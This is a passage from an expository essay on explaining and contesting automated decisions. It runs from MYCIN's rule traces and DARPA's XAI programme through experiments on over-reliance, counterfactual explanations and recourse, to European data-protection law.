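4. She typed HOW about the stain. MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN translated the rules it had run. The rules were built from a library of 60 standard parts, so the program could turn any of them into English. Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, and it would look for the condition that had blocked the relevant rule.

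A command like HOW would have suited the woman in the loan example. Its trace leads back to the recorded facts and their source, so she could have followed it to the two late payments and seen where the bank got its record of them.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) describes how little the explanations could help them. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put this reason into the program, so a student who asked for it could only get the rule back. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule that recommends two drugs together without mentioning that each strengthens the other.

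The rules also did not show how their authors had meant them to work. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was meant to stop MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking, but the trace printed both conditions as if they were the same kind of evidence. When several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so there was sometimes no medical reason for the order of its questions.

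Clancey found that doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them slowly and tentatively. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholics may breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weaker.

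William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, made much the same criticism of a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program could report that it had lowered a dose because the patient's blood calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes the drug more dangerous. To fix this, he built XPLAIN, a system that generated the advice program from stored medical facts and principles and recorded the reasons for each step.

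In the terms used for the refused loan, MYCIN offered an explanation but no justification. Its trace let a doctor contest the facts, such as a wrong stain result, but she needed the medical reasons behind a rule to contest it or to know when to break it. For example, an expert who knows that tetracycline blackens teeth can weigh that harm against the danger of an infection.

In the 1970s, Clancey's group thought of the recorded reason for a rule as objective proof that the rule was correct. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey saw such reasons as accounts of why someone had written the rule, useful for interpreting and improving it later.

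This line of work no longer applied once models trained on data replaced written rules, because a neural network has no expert's rule to print and no rule author to ask for a reason. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that expert systems had proved too brittle for the real world, and that summaries of their inner workings had not helped users understand them well enough.

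### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up the problem again in 2016, when it invited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI, or XAI. The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted people to understand and manage AI systems, and to trust them only as far as was warranted. The programme's typical users were an intelligence analyst sorting through a program's false alarms and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission, rather than decision subjects.

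Eleven teams did the technical work. Some changed neural networks to learn features people could recognise, some built interpretable models, and some fitted a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one, as LIME does. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on testing. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, and illustrated this with a graph that Gunning and Aha call "notional". Rudin's results on tables of data, including the COMPAS records, are evidence against that assumption as a general rule.

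The programme's most useful decision was to measure explanations by their effect on people. Teams were to ask users how clear and useful an explanation was, test whether users could predict what the system would do, and record whether they did the task better and trusted the system when they should. The programme treated finding and correcting the system's errors as "extra credit", although this is the main reason someone contesting a decision needs an explanation.

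DARPA's plan compared users who saw full explanations with users who saw partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that couldn't explain itself. The last comparison matters because an explainable model may be less accurate. Without it, a team could show that explanations helped people use its new model, but miss that those people would have done better with the ordinary system.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when a task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They also found explanations especially helpful when the AI was wrong, though larger experiments elsewhere had already suggested the opposite. Gunning had managed the programme, so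 the paper is partly a self-assessment.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants recruited online estimated the prices of twelve New York apartments. Most had help from a formula, which used either two features or eight. Some could see the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. For all but one apartment, every version gave the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

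People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had evidently understood it. Yet they followed its advice no more closely than people who used an eight-feature formula with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's prediction.

The researchers invented the last apartment so that the formula would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

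The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, some people read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared.

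The fourth experiment is better evidence because it tested the note directly, while the gain in the third comes from comparing separate experiments. Together, the two experiments suggest that a loan officer who reviews a refusal should read the application before looking at the score. They also complicate Rudin's argument for interpretable models. A public formula would let a defendant recalculate his own score, but an official who uses it every day may still overlook a case that it handles badly.

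### Whether explanations make people and AI more accurate together

Supporters of explanations often cited experiments in which people made better decisions after an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a common weakness in these studies, which was that the AI was far more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI therefore improved their results, but the AI would have done even better on its own.

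A person and an AI system achieve complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, to give explanations a fair chance of producing complementary performance. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The table compares their beer task with three earlier studies from their survey.

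| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | **87%** | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | **75%** | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | **75%** | 74% |
| Judging beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | **88%** |

The last row alone does not show that explanations helped, because it leaves out the group that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. That group scored 89 per cent. People and the AI did better together in all three tasks, but explanations never added a significant gain over the confidence figure.

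The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If an explanation prevents one mistake among the 42 and causes one among the 8, the overall score stays the same. But a person whom software has wrongly refused needs a reviewer who does well when the software is wrong.

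Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to be wary.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Replacing LIME's highlights in the reviews with phrases chosen by one of the researchers made no significant difference. A design that also presented the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference either. People agreed with doubtful advice less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw this design with the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence figure, but they were not significantly more accurate.

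Accepting wrong advice in this way is called over-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chat assistant that explained an AI system's advice, and linked over-reliance to how people felt about the system. People who trusted the system more agreed with it more and were worse at sticking to their own correct answers. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered also relied on the system more, but they made better decisions. These are correlations, but feeling that you understand a system and actually understanding it seem to have different effects.

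The pattern also appears when a language model writes the explanation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which people passed or rejected proposals. The model's recommendation alone brought their decisions closer to those of four experts. Adding a written rationale produced no further improvement.

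*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 4,589 participants. People did better with an explained recommendation than with no help, but only slightly better than with an unexplained one. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small benefit of adding an explanation may be an overestimate.

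Explanations might help people more than this research suggests, because few studies let participants learn from feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies and found only 10 that told participants whether their decisions had turned out to be right. Only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed with practice. Users who get such feedback might learn when to distrust an explanation. But lenders don't find out whether a refusal was right, and refusals are the decisions that people contest.

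### How explanations affect the people being judged

Experiments with decision subjects have mostly measured how people feel about decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. Citing this result, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that the mere presence of a human may not be enough to make a decision seem fairer.

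Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that researchers should ask how explanations serve the right to contest, rather than study them as ends in themselves. That would mean explaining how a system reached one result and also why an organisation built and adopted it, the kind of reason Clancey found missing from MYCIN. In later interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, 21 people who had rented out their homes asked for help in understanding and challenging decisions, and for clarity about who was responsible.

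In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin announced the results of an experiment on court rulings. According to the press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

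| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | **5.26** | **4.46** (how the AI works) or **4.33** (how it reached this result) |

Explanations lowered the intention to appeal by 0.8 to 0.9 points, though the average stayed above the middle of the scale. According to the researchers, explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel respected by the court. The increase in trust fits the earlier *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

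### Whether fewer appeals are a good result

The press release presents the results as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. Fewer appeals save losers time and money and let courts deal with other cases sooner if the rulings are right, but an explanation that persuades the loser to accept a wrong ruling does harm. The experiment varied the explanation and not the correctness of the ruling, so it can't separate these effects.

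Suppose that a court makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and that an appeal always corrects a wrong one.

| | Share of wrong decisions appealed | Share of right decisions appealed | Total appeals | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 40% | 400 | 40 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 30% | 30% | **300** | **30** |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 60% | 20% | **240** | **60** |

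Appeals fall in both cases with explanations, and they fall furthest where the court corrects the most errors. The total number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation worked. To judge that, researchers need to know which decisions people stop appealing.

The Dublin figures give some reason to suspect that the explanations reduced the intention to appeal by reassuring people. A general account of how the AI worked reduced that intention almost as much as an account of how it had reached its recommendation. Someone who reads only the general account learns nothing about whether the court decided her own case correctly, so she has no better grounds for accepting the result than before.

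*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between two reasons to let people contest decisions, correcting errors and respecting the dignity of the people before the court. On that view, an explanation that makes a losing party feel respected has value even if she does not appeal. But a plausible, false explanation would make her feel just as respected. A court or company that wants fewer challenges therefore has a motive to choose the most soothing explanation. Bordt and colleagues describe this conflict of interest between a bank and the applicant it refuses.

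In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) propose judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning what a person can do with the information, such as contest a decision. They argue that many deployed tools failed because their explanations were ones users could have guessed, could hardly verify or could not use. By this standard, a letter that raises trust but gives the reader nothing to check would fail.

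### What experiments with invented stakes can show

Because researchers assigned explanations at random, these experiments can establish that an explanation caused a change. They are less reliable for estimating how large the change would be outside the laboratory. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy, but participants did not risk losing a home or a job if they misjudged a beer review. In the Dublin experiment, participants said they intended to appeal a ruling that had no real consequences for them. Real litigants face deadlines, fees and lawyers' advice, and care far more about losing.

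Evidence from real cases is more limited. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI had affected people in the United Kingdom whose legal problems it helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluations instead relied on staff who used the tools to report how much time they saved and how satisfied they were.

Imaginary cases also have a weakness for studying contestability. The woman in the loan example can recognise the false late payment because she remembers paying her bills. A participant who imagines losing in court has no memories to compare with the explanation, so even a good one can't help her discover a mistake. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports avoided this problem by having people check their own files, but it didn't compare kinds of explanation. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking volunteers for their real details,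 planting an error in some of the records, and counting how many people find it with each kind of explanation.

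## Counterfactual explanations and whether they can show that a decision was wrong

An explanation can expose a mistake only if it contains something the reader can check. A counterfactual explanation contains only a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them how to get a better result next time. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000. Such an explanation is precise and easy for the bank to check.

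### How software finds a counterfactual

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turned this around. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the output reaches a target, while staying as close as possible to the original data. It looks for the altered data x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

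Here x is the applicant's recorded data, f(x′) is the score for the altered data, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance between the altered and the recorded data. λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target score. The software repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The answer depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested

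d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

For each feature k, this divides the size of the change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much it varies between people. A raise of 5 thousand therefore counts as a small change if applicants' incomes vary widely.

In the worked example, any one of four changes would raise the applicant's score from 510 to the 540 points she needs. Suppose the median absolute deviations (MADs) are 10,000 for income, 5,000 for debt, two years for residence and one for late payments.

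| Counterfactual | Change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 37.5 thousand | +7.5 | 10 | **0.75** |
| One late payment | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Debt of 6 thousand | −6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Four years at her address | +3 | 2 | 1.50 |

A bank that reports only the closest counterfactual will tell her about her income. If applicants' incomes varied less, with a MAD of 6 thousand, the distance for income would be 1.25 and the bank would tell her about late payments instead. The choice depends on other people's incomes, which have nothing to do with whether her file is correct. The distance is also undefined if more than half of applicants have the same number of late payments, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it.

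She would also score 540 with 2.5 thousand more income and 4 thousand less debt, but the distance is 1.05. This measure adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours altering one or two features. Squaring the changes before adding them favours small alterations to many features, which are harder to explain in a letter.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With plain squared distances, the search produced impossible people, including students with earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended measure, it changed only the exam score and, for the two black students among the five examples, their race. The network would have predicted an average grade for those two if they had been white and had a different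 exam score, so its predictions depended on race. But as the researchers point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race made no difference.

### Why firms like counterfactuals

A firm can supply counterfactuals without publishing its weights, describing how its model works or revealing anyone else's data. Wachter and colleagues argued that this answers the two main objections to a legal right to explanation, which are that complex models are too hard to explain and that explaining them would expose trade secrets and private information. They wanted firms to give counterfactuals to anyone who asked, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable, and even when a human had taken part in it. In 2025 the European Union's highest court suggested that an explanation of this type might satisfy the GDPR.

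Disclosing so little is also a weakness, because all four statements in the table are true and the bank chooses which of them the applicant reads. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for cases where a decision-maker picks the explanation that suits its own interests. A bank that preferred not to discuss its records could recommend a higher income every time without lying.

### Which counterfactual reveals the false late payment

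Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people find wrong data. The GDPR lets people correct false records, but in their reading it doesn't oblige a firm to identify the records that influenced a decision, so without a counterfactual to narrow the search, someone might have to check tens of thousands of entries. They also argued that their distance measure suits this purpose because it is a sensible model of errors that occur independently in single features.

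In the example, though, the closest counterfactual leads the applicant to check her income, which the bank has recorded correctly. Only the counterfactual about late payments helps her find the mistake, because a counterfactual reveals a false entry when the person's true record already meets its condition.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals. A bank that sent all four would have revealed its mistake, but a model with hundreds of features has far too many counterfactuals to list.

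### Advice that stops working

Much of the later research on counterfactuals concerned recourse. A counterfactual gives the values that would have led to approval but not how to reach them, and changing one value often changes another. If the applicant moved to another town for a job that paid 7,500 more, she would gain 30 points for income but lose 10 for length of residence, and the bank would refuse her again because she would have only 530 points. Causal recourse accounts for these side effects by looking for the easiest action that would lead to approval, rather than the smallest change in the data.

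Advice can also fail because the firm has updated its model. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that earlier advice could become invalid when a model was updated after corrections to the data, the passage of time or a move to another region. It also proved a trade-off between how much the applicant must change and the risk that the advice will fail. Advice that brings her to exactly 540 requires the least change, but it is useless if the pass mark rises to 545. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that searches for advice likely to remain valid after such updates, and tested it on lending and education data. According to *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), researchers also want advice to work despite small differences in the applicant's data and small deviations in how she carries it out.

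Advice on how to reverse a rejection can fail because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their activity on the code-sharing website GitHub. Suppose that 80 of every 100 active users are qualified. The company advises rejected applicants to be more active, and 100 unqualified people install a tool that posts automatically every day. Only 80 of the 200 active users are now qualified, so a retrained model may ignore activity or even count it against applicants, and the company may again reject the people who followed its advice.

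A master's degree would have been more likely to keep helping applicants after the model was retrained, because studying makes people more qualified, whereas GitHub activity is only a sign that they are. König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse and a method that recommends only actions likely to make the applicant qualified. Recommendations from the first two often stopped working after retraining, while those from the third kept working in a wide range of simulated settings. But following the third method's recommendations can take much more effort, as getting a degree does.

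Wachter and colleagues suggested that the firm contractually promise the result to anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain time. This protects the applicant from later changes to the model, and the firm bears the risk that its old model was wrong.

### Two senses in which a decision can be wrong

All this advice assumes that the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues instead assume it was wrong and ask what evidence would oblige a bank to reverse it. They compare the bank's decision with two standards. In the table, y is 1 if the applicant would repay, p is the true probability of repayment, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.

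| Decision | The bank approves if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | she would in fact repay | y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | her true features give her a high enough chance of repaying | p(true features) > τ |
| Actual | the model's estimate from the recorded features is high enough | estimate(recorded features) > τ |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose the bank lends only to applicants with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Refusing an applicant with an 80 per cent chance is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. Refusing an applicant with a 95 per cent chance is epistemically incorrect, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

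Both standards are the bank's own. "Normative" here refers to the principle the bank has adopted, such as lending to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a bank can hardly object to being held to its own rules.

This leaves out challenges to the rules themselves. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) includes objections that a decision is unfair or that an institution picked the wrong norm. In one imagined case, a bank explains that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age. Anti-discrimination law would also require the bank to justify its use of age, for instance on the grounds that the loan would run past her retirement.

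### Why explanations prove only an error nearby

Legal scholars and computer scientists have often hoped that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three versions of this idea, granting each time that the common-sense rule is correct:

- **Continuity:** very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a very similar case that the model would decide differently.
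- **Monotonicity:** an improvement in a feature such as income should never lower someone's chances. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, can reveal a feature that works in the wrong direction.
- **Reasons:** certain facts are enough to settle a case. An anchor, from a 2018 method by the inventors of LIME, is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision, and those conditions may conflict with such a rule.

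In the researchers' example from a set of German credit records, a decision tree refused a person who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more improved the person's chances. This looks absurd, but the error could be either the refusal or the approval of the larger loan. The researchers picked the most striking case they could find in a poor model. The model was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70 per cent of the time, because that was the share of good risks in the data.

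They also built a small example in which the correct answers are known. Each person has one feature, a number x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend to anyone with x of at least 0.5. The faulty model's estimate of that chance rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Explanation | Person | Conflict with common sense | Error nearby | Decision on this person |
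|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.20, refused | the model approves someone at 0.26 | that approval | **correct** |
| LIME | x = 0.60, approved | a higher x lowers the estimate | an estimate of 0.9 at x = 0.55 | **correct** |
| Anchor | x = 0.55, approved | the model approves everyone from 0.25 to 0.75, including people below 0.5 | the approval at x = 0.49 | **correct** |

In each row, the explanation is accurate, the common-sense rule is correct and the model has made a mistake, but the decision about the person in question is right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, counterfactuals and anchors show only that the model decides some nearby case wrongly. LIME shows even less, because it can establish only that the model's estimated probability is wrong for some nearby case, and only if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough. Since most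 models make mistakes somewhere, this is weak evidence that the decision about any one person was wrong.

Rules about reasons are an exception. If certain facts are enough for approval under a correct rule, and they are true of an applicant who was refused, the refusal is wrong. But she can show this by pointing to the rule and the refusal, without the anchor.

Dignum and colleagues list similarity among the arguments a person may use, as in "you approved someone just like me." If the standard is accuracy, this shows only that one of the two decisions was wrong. It may still have force as a demand for equal treatment, even if the bank should have refused both people. Whether a reviewer accepts it as such a demand depends on whether the institution values consistency in itself.

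The proofs concern what it takes to overturn a decision, but Huang and Grote require only grounds for a review. A person refused a loan for asking to borrow 38 too little would surely have those grounds. The proofs also concern general rules about how a model should behave, but the woman in the loan example doesn't need such a rule, because she compares the counterfactual with what she knows about her own payments.

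### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, such as which random numbers to start training with, and different choices would have produced other models that were equally justified.

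Suppose the bank could equally well have used any of ten models. Three would approve the applicant, and seven, including the one it used, would refuse her. If approval is the correct decision, seven models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, three are wrong. At least three in ten are wrong either way, which gives the general bound

probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

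The estimate for her is 0.3 because three of the ten models would approve her. It describes the process that produced the bank's model, which refused her. Either the three approvals are wrong, or the bank's refusal and those of the six other models are wrong, and the theorem doesn't establish which. To conclude that her refusal had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, she would also have to assume that the share of models that would approve her equals the probability that approval is correct.

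An estimate of zero disagreement isn't reassuring, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Ten models also give an imprecise estimate. If 3 of 10 approve the applicant, the approval rate among all the models the bank might have trained could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Small samples also tend to understate the disagreement. If exactly half of all possible models would approve her, samples of ten would give an average estimate of about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

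She can fairly argue that the outcome depended partly on choices the bank had no better reason to make than the alternatives. That is a good reason for someone to review her application again, but with seven models against three, it is a weak reason to approve it unless other evidence also supports approval.

The cause of the disagreement also matters. If the bank requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment and the ten estimates run from 88 to 92 per cent, all the models place her near the threshold. If they run from 60 to 99 per cent, the data contain too little about people like her, and a reviewer should look for more information. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report the disagreement in each person's case, using models drawn at random and built without reference to that person's data. Otherwise a bank could select models that gave the same result as its own decision.

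The bound assumes that the recorded features are accurate. In the loan example, all ten models would use a file that records two late payments, so they might all reject her application because of the same error.

### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

Wrong feature values are stronger evidence that a decision was wrong. If an applicant proves that her recorded data are wrong, and the bank's model approves her on the correct data, the refusal is epistemically contestable as long as the model is right. The bank could reject this conclusion only by questioning its own model.

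Freiesleben and colleagues propose that institutions help people find such errors by telling them which of their personal data were used and giving them what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of other inputs. For the woman in the example, one query with her true figures would be enough. But if the model had 652 features, like the larger models FinRegLab tested, she couldn't fill in the form herself and would need a copy of the file to start from.

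What-if access also requires the bank to keep the model it used. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) recommend recording the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the system at the time of each decision. They describe a dispute in which such facts mattered more than an explanation of the algorithm. When Air Berlin went bankrupt, the pricing software of its competitor Lufthansa raised fares by up to 30 per cent. Lufthansa first said the algorithm had acted on its own, but the German competition authority did not accept this as an excuse. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that the cheaper tickets had sold out and that each ticket type's price range was similar to earlier years.

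The remaining kind of evidence is information that the model did not use. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it would change the correct decision. It comes closest to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, since nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant will repay.

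They support this with a proof that, on average, the best possible decisions based on more information are wrong no more often than those based on less. The proof needs a condition that they don't state. The proof holds if the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail if the threshold is stricter. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 92 per cent chance of repaying and the bank requires 90 per cent. It approves them all, and about 8 default. The bank then learns that 50 of them have a 99 per cent chance and 50 have an 85 per cent chance. It now refuses the second 50, though about 43 of them would have repaid, so it makes far more mistakes than before. It may still save money, because defaults cost it more than lost customers do.

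The argument still holds when a refused applicant offers the evidence. If the new information raises her chance of repaying above 90 per cent, approving her will usually be right. If it doesn't, the refusal stands. In practice, though, the bank has no model that includes her job contract, so she has to persuade a person that it raises her chance enough, and the result may depend on how well she negotiates.

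### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote reach a similar proposal by looking at how decisions go wrong. In one of their cases, employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. A lawsuit alleged discrimination. The useful counterfactual for Behm is that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but that isn't enough, because he also had to show that his condition had affected the result and didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

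Freiesleben and colleagues' second case is an invented patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your risk would not be high" shows him which pattern the model applied, and his diagnosis is a reason why it doesn't fit him. They call the diagnosis overruling evidence. Yaojun can use it only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

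Counterfactuals help least with errors in the data. Such errors are usually random, so nobody can design a procedure that selects the right counterfactual in advance.

People can't change most of the features that matter for contesting a decision as discriminatory, such as race or age, so recourse tools leave them out. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected applicant should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, not only the closest one. If an extra year of experience would have got him the job, but so would being white, he has grounds for complaint whichever change is smaller. Checking for this takes many tests, because discrimination may appear only when several traits change together. A model might favour white men but treat white women and black men no better than black women. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

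Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could ask about his personality test, and the employer couldn't answer, truthfully but uselessly, that a doctorate would have got him the job. The proposal resembles what-if access but adds case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would help to choose the questions. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject to a patient with headaches who knows her own habits but doesn't know which of them matter until a doctor asks about them.

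### Objections to giving people access

People who learn what a model rewards may try to game it. Huang and Grote worry that access to this information could widen existing inequalities, because people who are already privileged are the most able to exploit it. Wachter and colleagues reply that a limited number of counterfactuals reveals little. The work of König and colleagues also suggests that the danger depends on which feature a person changes. Someone who pays off debt to raise her score also becomes better able to repay a loan, and correcting a false record of a late payment isn't gaming.

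Repeated queries can also reveal the model itself, or private information about the people in its training data. The bank's formula has one starting score and four weights, so someone could work out all of it from five well-chosen queries that return a score. A bare "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less, but would be less useful to someone trying to locate an error. Researchers are developing methods that protect privacy, but these also require a limit on the number of queries. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake, and accept that a lower limit will leave some people without the evidence they need.

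Firms also object to the cost of training several models, keeping old ones and answering everyone who sends in new evidence. Some critics add that these requirements hold software to a higher standard than human officials, and would rather have independent bodies test models before use, as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote answer that such testing gives the individual no part in the process, but they don't say how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues are stricter, and doubt that an institution should automate its decisions if it can't give people the means to contest them.

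The objection about the burden on the individual is harder to answer. Under all these proposals, the person who knows least about the system still has to suspect an error, find it and prove it. Case workers would help, but they are expensive. The cost varies greatly with the kind of error. To correct the false late payment, the bank would have to send the applicant four recorded values and run its formula once more, whereas Yaojun would need someone who understood both the model and his illness.

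## A refused phone contract and Uber's deactivated drivers under European law

American credit law lets a lender use software alone to refuse an applicant, as long as the lender gives its reasons. European law also limits which decisions a computer may make alone. It entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them, to learn how a computer used it, and in many cases to have a person review the result. Much of the wording is decades old, but courts have only recently decided what it requires.

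### From France's 1978 law to the GDPR

France adopted early rules on automated decisions in January 1978, in its law on data processing, files and freedoms. Courts could not base a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public offices and companies could use such a profile when judging someone's conduct, but not as the only basis for their decision. The law also let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

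The European Union took up both ideas in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on an automated assessment of things such as their work or creditworthiness. Article 12 gave them a right to know the logic behind such decisions. Article 15 was hardly ever applied in practice, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

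The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. The table shows what its main provisions would give the woman in the loan example if she lived in the EU and software alone had refused her.

| Provision | Right | What it gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) and (3) | a copy of the personal data an organisation is using | the file with two late payments |
| Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | an account of how the bank got from her file to a refusal |
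| Article 16 | correction of inaccurate data | removal of the false late payment |
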